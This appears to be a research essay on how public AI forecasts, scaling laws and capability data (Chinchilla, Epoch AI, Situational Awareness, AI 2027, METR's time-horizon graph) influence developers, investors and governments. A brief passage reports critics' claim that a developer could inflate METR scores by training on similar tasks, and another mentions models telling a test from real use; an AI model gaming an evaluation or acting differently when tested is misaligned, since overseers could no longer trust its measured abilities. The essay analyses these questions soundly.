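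Together these effects let followers keep reaching old frontiers while the biggest spenders move on to new ones. The leaders lose their advantage only if performance reaches a ceiling, as it did in reading handwritten digits, where further gains have little practical use. The basic model assumes that every developer's budget stays constant and that everyone can use the same improvements. In practice the leaders have raised their spending faster than others and kept some improvements to themselves, which widens the gap. Releasing a model's weights narrows the gap at once, because others can then use the model without training their own.

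A demonstration may make no difference to a developer that can't yet afford to imitate it. Cottier estimates that the final training run cost about $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B two years later. A group with $2 million in 2020 had to wait for costs to fall, while a company with $20 million and the right staff could have started immediately. The poorer group's best hope was that the publicity would attract a sponsor. For example, the cloud company CoreWeave gave free computing power to EleutherAI, an independent research collective, but even that was not enough to replicate GPT-3.

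In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best models with downloadable weights trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. That estimate is now a year old, and it is based on benchmark scores, which can make a trailing model look closer than it is in everyday use. The lag also doesn't measure the demonstration effect, because nobody can observe when followers would have reached the same level without an example to follow.

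### Forecasts before the first working system

A forecast is weaker evidence of feasibility than a working system, but it can come first. In the $3 billion example, the company needs a probability above one in three. A respected forecast might raise its estimate from 20% to 40%, enough for it to go ahead. Once a rival has a working system and the estimate is 95%, a forecast can add at most five points, and the company has already decided. The demonstration effect of a forecast is therefore largest before any working system exists.

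Soviet leaders received several such early signals about the atomic bomb. According to the Carnegie Corporation (1995), Soviet researchers learned of the advancing American and German nuclear programmes from a *New York Times* article in 1940. In February 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* cited recent papers, most of them foreign, as evidence that a chain reaction in uranium was possible. Most Soviet experts still expected practical uses to take a long time.

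Secret intelligence had more influence. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, write that reports of massive British and American efforts overturned the assumption that a weapon was far off, and led the Kremlin to take more interest in its own scientists. The Maud Report, which was part of this intelligence, was essentially a forecast about a weapon that nobody had built. Stalin responded by starting a small project in the middle of a desperate war, and ordered the crash programme only after the bombing of Hiroshima.

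A public AI forecast would probably have less influence than the Maud Report did. British scientists wrote that report for their own government, and Soviet intelligence had evidence that Britain was acting on it, but Beria still worried that it might be disinformation. An outside forecaster does not commit billions of dollars to a prediction, so a sceptical investor has less reason to believe it. A developer's forecast is more convincing if the company is visibly spending its own money because it expects the forecast to be right.

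By this reasoning, developers now learn little from a prediction that AI will become good at hacking, because they have seen Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A prediction could change more minds about an ability that no system has shown, such as running a research laboratory without human direction. Sceptical readers will want technical reasons to believe such a prediction, and those reasons can also guide developers.

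## Scaling laws: forecasts that also say how to build

Scaling laws are the clearest case of a forecast whose technical reasoning also guides developers, because the formula that predicts how much extra compute will improve a model also helps a company decide how to use that compute.

### The 2020 scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured the exponent b in the power law that links loss L to training compute C, L = a · C^(−b). When they allocated compute efficiently, b was about 0.050. Ten times the compute therefore lowers the loss by about 11% (10^(−0.050) ≈ 0.89), and halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. Someone setting a budget needs to know both that the returns diminish steeply and that they were dependable across eight orders of magnitude of compute.

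The paper also found that models of the same size did almost equally well whether they were deep and narrow or shallow and wide, so developers could spend less effort on a model's shape. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any extra compute to make the model larger. The number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) should grow as C^0.73, where C is the compute budget, and the amount of training text only as C^0.27. A developer with ten times the compute would train a model about 5.4 times as large on about 1.9 times as much text.

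### How Chinchilla changed the recipe

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) concluded that this advice was wrong. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, they trained over 400 models and found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, each should grow about 3.2 times.

They blamed the disagreement partly on the learning-rate schedule, which controls how much each training step changes the model. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run. A model stopped partway through a long schedule does worse than one whose schedule was set to end there, so they had misjudged how well a model could do with a given amount of text. Most of Kaplan's models were also much smaller than those in the later study.

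Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in a formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss at the end of training, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text.
- E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- A/N^α is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters.
- B/D^β is the penalty for training on a limited amount of text.
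- A, B, α and β are constants estimated from the experiments. The exponents α and β determine how quickly each penalty shrinks.

Training takes about 6ND operations, so on a fixed compute budget C, a larger model must train on less text. At the best split, making the model slightly larger would reduce the first penalty by as much as training on less text would increase the second. N should therefore grow as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half.

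To test the idea, the team used the same amount of compute as for Gopher, DeepMind's largest language model, to train a model a quarter of the size on over four times the data. This model, Chinchilla, beat Gopher and several other large models on a wide range of tests. It also needed less compute to run, so it was more practical on smaller hardware.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (billions) | Tokens per parameter |
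|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3 | 175 | 300 | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | 178 | 300 | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 | 300 | 1.1 |
| MT-NLG | 530 | 270 | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 | 1,400 | 20 |

The first four models came from different developers, yet all used about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute this choice to the 2020 paper and to GPT-3's training setup. These two influences are hard to separate, since a company could have copied GPT-3 without looking at the formula. Still, a shared mistake is better evidence of copying than a shared success would be, because several companies could have found the right answer independently. If the 2020 paper caused the mistake, its publication encouraged followers to build large models but also led them to waste some compute.

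### Epoch AI's correction

The Chinchilla formula had mistakes of its own. Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated the best split by three methods, the third of which was fitting the formula. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI tried to repeat that fit. They read each model's size and compute from the position of its dot on a chart in the original paper, and its loss from the dot's colour, then fitted the formula to 240 of these points.

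The published constants did not fit the recovered data well. At Chinchilla's scale, they implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the other two methods gave about 20, the ratio DeepMind had used for Chinchilla. The confidence interval on one exponent ran only from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval that narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, but DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500.

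There were two causes. DeepMind's researchers had averaged the errors across runs instead of adding them up, which made their fitting software stop too early. One of the paper's lead authors confirmed this. The paper had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, enough to overstate the data penalty by about 13% for a typical dataset. Epoch AI's corrected version is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

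This gives about 20 tokens per parameter, consistent with the other two methods. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) later recovered the data from the same chart with a more precise method. Its results support the wider interval, estimated at more than forty times the published width, and do not change the main finding of equal scaling.

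The corrected formula also gives a rough estimate of how much the Chinchilla recipe could have helped a follower. It puts Gopher's loss at 2.000 and Chinchilla's at 1.974. Although this difference is small, a developer using Chinchilla's split could have matched Gopher with about half the compute. When frontier compute grows fivefold a year, it doubles in about five months, so halving the compute needed saves about that much time. A one-off 10% rise in compute would save only 22 days. Publishing the recipe would have saved the full five months only if everyone had otherwise kept using Gopher's split, which seems unlikely.

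Epoch AI's correction helped developers much less. By Epoch's formula, switching from 70 tokens per parameter to 20 would save about 15% of the compute at Chinchilla's scale. A developer that had copied Chinchilla's ratio would save nothing, and other researchers had already confirmed that model size and training data should grow together.

Checking a published formula is both trend research and capability research, because forecasters and engineers use the same constants. Epoch AI lists scaling laws among its research topics, alongside trends in compute and data. In this case forecasters probably gained more, since they learned how uncertain the exponents were and got a better estimate of the loss that no amount of compute can remove. Developers would gain more from a correction to a recipe they were following, such as the one Hoffmann and colleagues made to the 2020 law.

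Anyone with the PDF could recover most of DeepMind's results from the chart, so a developer that publishes a detailed plot but keeps the table private has withheld less than it may think.

### From "AI and Compute" to GPT-4

In May 2018, OpenAI's post *AI and Compute* estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. OpenAI gave a policy reason for publishing it, arguing that even a reasonable chance of rapid progress made it urgent to work on safety and malicious use, and that "foresight is essential to responsible policymaking".

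An investor could also have learned from the post that the largest runs had plenty of room to grow. OpenAI believed that they used hardware costing only a few million dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. The post ended by inviting readers to apply for jobs at OpenAI. Greg Brockman, then its chief technology officer, used the trend to argue that AGI might plausibly come soon. In *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, a guest post for AI Impacts, Ben Garfinkel replied that the same data could easily support the opposite conclusion.

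OpenAI could draw its chart because other researchers had published enough detail about their systems. It counted the operations for most systems from their published designs, and checked most of the results with the people who had built the systems. Five years later, OpenAI's own *GPT-4 Technical Report* left out such details, including the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4".

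OpenAI didn't say how much each reason mattered. Competition alone would have been enough reason for the secrecy, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI thought the details were dangerous. The company planned to share more with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh both concerns against the scientific value of openness.

OpenAI continued to publish about prediction. It fitted the curve L = aC^b + c, where L is loss, C is compute, and c is the loss that more compute cannot remove, to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. OpenAI also used models with at most a thousandth of the compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve problems in a programming test, and did well except on the easiest group of problems. It called such predictions important for safety and said it would register more before future training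 runs.

In its published charts, OpenAI set GPT-4's compute to 1 and expressed every other model's as a fraction of it, so the charts do not reveal how many operations GPT-4 took. Rivals learned that scaling predictions still worked at this size, which would make a large training run look less risky, but they did not learn how to reproduce the model.

### What researchers still publish

Scaling research continued after GPT-4. Works such as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) now explain the 2020 and 2022 results to newcomers as standard background, and newer papers cover conditions that the old formulas left out.

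For example, the Chinchilla recipe minimises the compute used in training and ignores the compute needed to run the model afterwards. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) includes the compute used to answer questions, and finds that it is more efficient to train a smaller model for longer than Hoffmann and colleagues recommended. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) addresses a shortage of fresh text by estimating how much new data a repeated token is worth. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) extends the approach to models that use only some of their parameters for each token. It also credits DeepSeek with showing in 2024 that better data makes training more efficient.

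Reinforcement learning is now a large part of training, but until recently little was publicly known about how to scale it. Several papers have begun to fill the gap. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) fitted a power law to 63 models, all from the Qwen2.5 family and trained on mathematics problems.

The most detailed guidance comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a collaboration between Meta, several universities and the company Periodic Labs. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour) and fitted this curve:

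R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of test problems that the model solves after C units of reinforcement learning compute, and R₀ is the share it solves at the start. A is the ceiling R approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute that brings half the possible gain, and B controls how steep the curve is. A and B here are unrelated to the A and B in the Chinchilla formula.

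The method that does best in a small experiment may have a lower ceiling than others. By fitting the curve to the early part of a run, a developer can identify such a method and drop it before paying for the rest. Khatri and colleagues used the curve to compare published methods and combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL. One of these choices, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer, raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in their tests. Most of the ingredients were already public, so the paper helped followers mainly by showing which ones were worth using at scale.

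They then fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and correctly predicted its performance at 100,000. This was a much easier test than the one OpenAI set itself with GPT-4, because they extrapolated to twice the compute instead of thousands of times as much, and the model and training data stayed the same.

Developers can use other results to decide how to allocate compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates that the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rises from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. Those models are tiny compared with frontier models, and the paper does not extrapolate beyond the range of compute it tested. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) gives power laws for the best model size and training settings, but describes the existing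 literature as small.

Khatri and colleagues defend this kind of openness as a way to widen access. They argue that without a way to predict which methods will scale, researchers have to run large experiments to find out, which most academics can't afford. Such predictions would also help companies with modest budgets, including careless ones.

### A plan for followers or a measure for outsiders

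Kaplan, McCandlish and Dario Amodei, who helped discover the scaling laws, later co-wrote the Anthropic paper *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). The paper suggests that predictable overall improvement and the appearance of useful abilities drive rapid development. It states this as a belief about the technology, and doesn't separate the effect of publishing the laws from the effect of the models.

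How much publishing scaling laws added depends on who already knew about them. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that he and a group at OpenAI were among the first to recognise them, in 2019 and 2020. *Just Pivot to AI*, a forum discussion, includes the view that it was extremely risky and unethical to do anything that might convince more people of the idea while it was little known, and the reply that people knew a less formal version well before 2019. Both could be right, because a researcher may suspect that bigger models work better but be unable to persuade a finance department without a formula.

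Rich companies could probably have rediscovered the Chinchilla result once they thought to look for it. In the second of its three methods, DeepMind trained models at nine compute budgets, the largest about half a percent of Gopher's. A company that could pay to train a model like Gopher could also pay for those experiments, but it lacked a reason to doubt the 2020 recipe. Smaller followers gained more from publication because they had less money for experiments and fewer people who could design them.

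The case for publication is that it let outsiders predict progress too. Before 2020, a regulator who asked what a hundredfold increase in compute would achieve could expect little more than opinions. Afterwards, the regulator could consult a published curve, although it predicted loss much better than it predicted dangerous abilities. Outsiders who checked DeepMind's results also found errors that DeepMind had missed, which they could not have done if it had kept those results private.

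But to apply the Chinchilla formula to a particular model, an outsider needs its parameter count (N) and number of training tokens (D), which are among the details OpenAI withheld for GPT-4. The developer has both numbers and can use every published improvement to the formula. Publishing recipes while hiding the size and data of actual models therefore gives developers most of the benefit. If companies instead disclosed the size and data of their models but kept their training methods private, they would help regulators more and give less help to developers trying to catch up.

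OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, now wants regulators to make laboratories publish their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems (The Next Web, *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, 2026). A company could report that progress without releasing a training recipe, though its rivals would still learn how far ahead it was.

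## Who learns something new from a public forecast

A rival laboratory, an investor and a government can all read the same chart of AI progress, but they start with different knowledge. Figures already familiar to the engineers who trained a model may surprise an official who has never used it. To judge a forecast's effect, one has to ask what each audience already knew, what it learned from the forecast and what it then did.

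Behaviour is the hardest of these to connect to a forecast. Occasionally a reader says publicly, or a record shows, that a forecast influenced a decision. More often, someone acts in line with a forecast after it comes out, and commentators infer a connection. The inference is weak because people who act this way often held similar views before they read the forecast.

### Frontier developers

A frontier developer can learn nothing from an outside estimate of its own model except how much outsiders have worked out. It sees its own results months before outsiders can test the model, and it knows how many chips it has ordered and which experiments failed. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from its own smaller models, while the least certain entries in Epoch AI's database could be wrong by a factor of 30.

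Public timelines add little to a leading AI company's plans. OpenAI's 2018 charter committed it to trying to build AGI. In October 2024, six months before the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026. Companies that make such statements in public have presumably discussed them at length in private. Some of the expertise behind the best-known public forecasts also came from these companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led *AI 2027*, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, both worked at OpenAI until April 2024.

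Developers know less about each other than about themselves. Anthropic can't look up how much compute OpenAI used for its latest model, so an independent estimate may help, although the companies may also learn about each other from staff they hire and suppliers they share. An executive who wants a bigger budget might show the board an outsider's chart because it looks less self-serving than the company's own. This is plausible, but the evidence would be in board papers, which no developer seems to have published.

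### Followers and suppliers

Public trend data fills a real gap for a company that has never trained a large model. Suppose a follower wants to know what it would cost to match the training run of Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at about 5×10^26 FLOP. If one rented chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, the bill is

5×10^26 / (4×10^14 × 3,600) × $2 ≈ $700 million

The speed and price are round numbers for illustration, and a follower could get real ones from a cloud company in an afternoon. It would struggle to get the compute figure without Epoch AI or a similar group. The resulting bill is only a rough estimate. If Epoch AI's figure is accurate only to within a factor of three, the true bill could be anywhere from about $230 million to $2.1 billion. A start-up with $50 million can still safely conclude that it should not try, but a company with $700 million doesn't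 know whether it has enough.

Compute data may therefore discourage more followers than it encourages, by steering them towards cheaper work such as adapting a model with downloadable weights. The few that can afford a large training run probably learn more from published methods such as DeepSeek-R1's. Most groups that wanted to imitate GPT-3 mainly lacked computing power, which compute data doesn't provide.

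Public forecasts can also inform suppliers, who are easy to overlook. Chip designers, data-centre builders and power companies have to commit money years before demand arrives, and a young supplier may not have a large customer willing to share its plans. It could use a published trend line for training compute to show a bank evidence of future demand. This is a guess about how such firms use the data, since small companies have little reason to disclose how they set their budgets.

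### From essay to hedge fund

The best-documented case of a forecast attracting investment is *Situational Awareness*, which Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published in June 2024. The 165-page essay argued that AGI was plausible by 2027 and that far more capable systems could soon follow. Strangers then contacted him hoping to invest, which prompted him to start a hedge fund, according to a New York Times account that Business Standard reprinted as *Inside the meltdown of an AI wunderkind's high-flying hedge fund*. He named the fund after the essay and raised $100 million that November.

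The early backers included Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. Stanciuc (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value*, puts their backing at roughly $225 million. Friedman and Gross were already funding AI start-ups before the essay came out, so they may have learned more from it about Aschenbrenner than about AI.

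People who knew the subject less well were harder to persuade, though they could all have read the essay for free. When Aschenbrenner visited New York to raise money around the summer of 2025, three people he approached told The New York Times that they saw him as a lightweight and a one-hit wonder. Blackstone, the world's largest investor in hedge funds, turned him down. Another investor asked what he would do if the AI revolution didn't go as hoped, and recalled getting no detailed answer.

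The fund's strategy followed from the forecast. If developers kept training larger models, they would need memory chips, buildings and electricity, so the fund bought shares in companies that supply them, such as SK Hynix, CoreWeave and Bloom Energy. It returned over 200% in 2025, one investor told The New York Times, and another 439% in the first half of 2026.

Much of this was borrowed money. Stanciuc reports leverage of roughly four to one. If that means the fund held four dollars of assets for every dollar its investors put in, the investors would lose all their money if the holdings fell 25%. AI shares dropped sharply in July 2026, lenders demanded repayment, and the fund had to find buyers for about $20 billion of stocks in 30 hours. Ken Griffin's firm Citadel bought much of the portfolio at a discount.

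Reports of the fund's size before the crash range from just over $20 billion to $45 billion, perhaps because some count borrowed money. The latest figure is more than $10 billion, including an estimated $5 billion stake in Anthropic, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*, which cites a Financial Times report from November 2026. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* reports that the fund lost 65% in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year to September.

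The gains and losses are weak evidence of whether the essay was right, because AI shares go up when investors expect more spending on AI, whether or not AGI arrives in 2027. Stanciuc blames the collapse on leverage and poor diversification, and suggests the underlying idea may well be correct. That seems fair, although the shares had fallen partly because investors doubted that AI would be as transformative as promised.

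Aschenbrenner still invests on the basis of forecasts. *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that his fund projected Anthropic's annualised revenue could reach $1.2 trillion by the end of 2027, or $420 billion under more cautious assumptions. Analysts expected revenue of about $130 billion for the whole of 2027. An annualised figure extrapolates from sales at one moment, so the two measures are not directly comparable, but the gap is far too wide to be explained by this alone.

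Other investors use trend research too. The venture capital firm Sequoia, for example, has used METR's time-horizon graph to support its case for AI. Forecasts can also frighten investors. In February 2026 Citrini Research, a financial research firm, published a scenario in which AI agents raise output while consumer spending collapses, and press reports blamed it for a fall in technology and financial shares. Developers' executives may have more influence than outside forecasters. NDTV Profit's *He Wrote A Seminal AI Paper At 24* (2026) describes how comments by Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman had added to investors' fears of a slowdown in AI development before AI shares fell steeply in October.

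### Did the fund speed up AI?

Most of the fund's trading probably did not directly help AI development. When it bought CoreWeave shares on the stock market, the money went to whoever sold them, not to CoreWeave. It also made large bets against companies such as Adobe that it expected AI to replace, and those bets did not pay for chips.

Headline sums can be misleading, as the fund's regulatory filing for the end of September shows. The filing lists positions worth about $1.58 billion, according to *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks* (Singh, 2026). When the individual positions are added up, about $1.04 billion of this is the value of shares on which the fund held call options, which are rights to buy at a fixed price. An option normally costs much less than the share. The fund owned about $530 million of shares, most of them in SharonAI, an Australian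 cloud company.

Private investments are different, because a company that sells new shares gets cash to spend. The fund has invested in Anthropic, the chip start-up MatX and Fluidstack, which helps build data centres. The sums are still small beside a trillion-dollar build-out. If all $225 million from the early backers had bought extra compute in a single year, the earlier formula for a one-off rise (with compute growing fivefold a year) gives a saving of a little over an hour. The whole $5 billion Anthropic stake would save about 27 hours. That overstates the effect, because $5 billion is the stake's current value, not what the fund paid, and other investors might well have bought the same shares.

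The fund could have had a larger effect by influencing other investors, whose buying can raise share prices and let infrastructure companies raise money more cheaply. The Straits Times' *Who is Leopold Aschenbrenner and why is Wall Street watching?* reports that investors looking for the next big AI trade closely studied the fund's quarterly filings. If enough of them copied its purchases, the essay influenced far more money than the fund ever managed. Nobody seems to have measured how many did, and many people who had never heard of Aschenbrenner also bought the shares.

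### Readers in Washington and Beijing

*Situational Awareness* is widely known in Washington, but few of its readers there have been named. The Straits Times reports that it gained traction among policymakers but doesn't identify any of them. Ivanka Trump recommended it on social media in September 2024, when she held no government post.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. Aschenbrenner had predicted in an essay five months earlier that the US government would end up running an AGI project, and had made the same comparison. Some people therefore suspect that the essay influenced the commission, which is possible but unproven. The recommendation, which proposes long-term contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, cites neither Aschenbrenner nor any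 other forecaster. The commission could also have reached the idea independently, because it exists to study competition with China and Americans have called for new Manhattan Projects ever since the original.

*AI 2027* reached at least one reader at the top of government. In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the paper by one of Douthat's recent guests, meaning Kokotajlo. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well.

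Commentators disagreed about what this meant. Some thought *AI 2027* had failed, since it was meant to make a slowdown thinkable and Vance had immediately turned to the race with China. Others were impressed that a vice president would discuss a pause at all. *AI 2027* did not create the administration's priority of beating China or visibly weaken it. In February 2025, two months before *AI 2027* appeared, Vance had already told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) describes an administration that spent its first year dismantling its predecessor's safety measures and still saw beating China as an existential priority in May 2026.

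Vance did not seem to expect machines to overtake human workers within a few years. He told Douthat that new technology usually makes workers more productive, and gave the example of bank tellers, whose numbers he said had grown since cash machines were introduced. Slow Boring's *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously* points out that teller employment peaked in 2007 and has since fallen by about half. Someone can read a forecast with interest and go on thinking as before. Douthat told Kokotajlo that he had spent about two hours on dark thoughts after reading *AI 2027*, before his job and children distracted him.

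A working system seems to have made more of an impression on Vance than *AI 2027* did. In spring 2026 White House officials heard a briefing on Anthropic's Mythos model, which reportedly found flaws easily in some of the most trusted security software. Vance grew more concerned after the briefing, according to TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs*, and in April he held a call with the heads of the leading AI companies and told them they all needed to work together. Reading *AI 2027* may have prepared him to take the briefing seriously, but only the briefing led to a documented action. The briefing also gave him something specific to do, since companies can start fixing software flaws right away but can do little immediately about a scenario set in 2027.

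Even less is known about readers in Beijing. There seems to be no public record of a Chinese official discussing either text, so claims that they alarmed the Chinese leadership are conjecture. Both are free online and would interest a Chinese strategist. *Situational Awareness* urges the United States to win the race. *AI 2027* describes China's response, in which Beijing merges its AI companies' research into a single effort and steals an American model. An official who read it would learn what some well-informed Americans expect China to do, and might conclude that American security services expect it too.

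### "Enough about AI timelines"

In 2025, the head of PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for an indefinite pause in frontier model development, started a dispute on the Effective Altruism Forum about whether people still learn anything useful from forecasts. In her post "Enough about AI timelines", she argued that people had known for at least two years that the risk of catastrophe was too high and too close, and that it was time to work on solutions. She thought a good plan should still make sense if the forecast changes slightly, as a campaign for a pause does whether AGI is three years away or ten.

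She also complained that people misuse the forecasts they read. Some abandon a promising project because its best years would come after the median date, as if that date were a deadline. Imagine an advocate whose median is the end of 2028. She thinks the chance that her work will still matter is 80% in 2027, 60% in 2028 and 50% in 2029. One project would do 1 unit of good in 2027, 2 in 2028 and 5 in 2029. A quicker one would do 2 units every year. If she ignores everything after 2028, the quick project looks better, with 4 units to the slow one's 3. If she weights each year by its probability, the slow project is better, with 4.5 units to 3.8. Reducing the forecast to one date would lead her to a worse decision, even though the forecast described her uncertainty correctly. The title of *AI 2027* encourages the same mistake, although a footnote on its front page says its authors' median estimates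 for AGI were somewhat later.

The main reply came from the commenter who credited forecasts with winning governments' attention. The commenter accepted the point about medians but rejected the claim that people already know what they need to, arguing that most people do not expect dramatic AI within the decade, including most of those who might make the most important decisions. The post's author agreed that many people still had to learn about this possibility, but doubted that timelines were the way to teach them. She said timelines cause panic and encourage people to quibble with the model instead of facing the evidence. She expected elites to become more receptive once the wider public was worried.

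The commenter answered that a specific forecast can also rouse people who vaguely feel that nothing can be done, and added that published models sometimes give longer timelines than the ones people discuss at AI companies and Bay Area house parties. If that is right, a careful forecast might alarm complacent officials, but it might also calm excited investors by giving longer timelines than they expected.

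The commenter has the stronger argument about what people know. Blackstone was unmoved by a famous forecast, and Vance, who had read one, still seemed to expect an ordinary technological change. But this makes the attention hazard more serious, because some powerful people who learn from a forecast may use it to build AI faster. The author's doubts about timelines also matter, because a forecast that readers argue about and then forget will neither protect anyone nor speed up AI development.

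### Knowledge and power compared

The ratings below are judgements, not measurements. They assume a public forecast or data series that contains no training recipe.

| Audience | How much it learns | How much it could speed up AI | Best evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Little about themselves, some about rivals | A great deal | None public |
| Followers and suppliers | A fair amount, mainly for budgeting | A little each, more together | Mostly inferred |
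| Investors | Little for AI specialists, more for the rest | A great deal together | Money that followed *Situational Awareness* |
| US government | Potentially a lot | A great deal, and it could also slow AI down | Vance's remarks on *AI 2027* |
| Chinese government | Unknown | A great deal, and it could also slow AI down | None public |

Developers have the most direct control over AI but the least to learn from outsiders. A public forecast is therefore most likely to have a large effect through generalist investors and governments, which have much to learn and the means to act on it. Investors can act faster than governments but have fewer options. The same forecast could lead a government to subsidise data centres or to restrict them, and lawmakers already use compute figures to decide which developers a law should cover.

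## The dispute over METR's time-horizon graph

METR publishes its time-horizon graph to help people prepare for dangerous AI, and the graph has reached investors and governments. Some people who share METR's aim think the graph will make dangerous AI arrive sooner. One of them wrote a task for the test the graph is based on.

### How METR makes the graph

METR begins with a set of tasks, about 170 in the original paper, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as guessing which of several files contains a password. The longest take eight hours or more. METR researcher David Rein describes one of these in the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. The person or model has to repair a neural network's scrambled embeddings (the lists of numbers it uses to represent words).

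Skilled professionals attempt many of the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that one very slow attempt doesn't dominate. It estimates the times for the rest, including most of the longer tasks. Each AI model then tries the tasks, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person t minutes, and b controls how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is h, the task length at which the chance is 50%. If h is 60 minutes and b is 1, the model should complete 80% of 15-minute tasks and a third of two-hour tasks. The horizon measures how much human work the model can replace, not how long it can work alone, because the model usually finishes much faster than a person would.

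When METR published the graph in March 2025, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of 59 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every seven months for six years. If that continued, they would reach a working month, or 167 hours, in 2030.

Horizons then grew about sixfold in nine months, doubling every three and a half months, according to METR's January note on the graph's limits (METR, 2026). The individual measurements are imprecise. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. The note's writer, who was also a main author on the original paper, still trusts the long-run trend because the tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so moderate errors barely change the slope.

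By February 2026 models had "nearly saturated" even an expanded set of tasks, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). In May METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

Critics doubted the graph well before that. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post from December 2025, counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that frontier models moved through that year. It argued that a developer could raise its score by training on similar problems, since METR had published descriptions of its tasks. It also suggested that the logistic curve itself might be producing the exponential trend, but a METR employee tried a different curve and got the same trend. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are contrived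 and that METR relied on a very small, biased sample of its peers.

If the criticisms are right, some of the graph's harm could come from readers trusting it too much, and METR can reduce that harm by publishing caveats. Caveats won't help if investors understand the trend correctly and want to profit from it.

### Christiano's case for sharing capability information

The argument over publishing such results began before the graph existed. In 2023, when METR was still called ARC Evals, its staff asked Paul Christiano, who had helped start the project, why he wanted them to share more of what they learned about language models. He replied with the essay that raised the overhang objection to delay. The essay makes two claims that are easy to confuse.

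One argument is that understanding AI capabilities reduces risk. Developers who underestimate a model may protect it too lightly against theft, or wrongly assume it can't tell a test from real use. Governments respond to evidence of dangerous abilities, so they may respond too late if the evidence stays private. Christiano thought a realistic improvement in understanding could cut risk by "tens of percent". He expected a much smaller effect on the speed of development, because the people developing AI already worked with the models every day and were running short of chips and trained staff.

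His other claim is that speeding up language-model agents is neutral or even good for safety. The agents he had in mind break a job into steps that people can follow, and better agents of this kind would let developers reach a given level of ability with weaker underlying models. Because of the overhang, he also expected early work on agents to slow progress later. He guessed that bringing progress forward by one day would give back half a day later on, when a day would be worth about twice as much to safety researchers because they could study more powerful systems. On those numbers the gain exactly cancels the loss:

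−1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0

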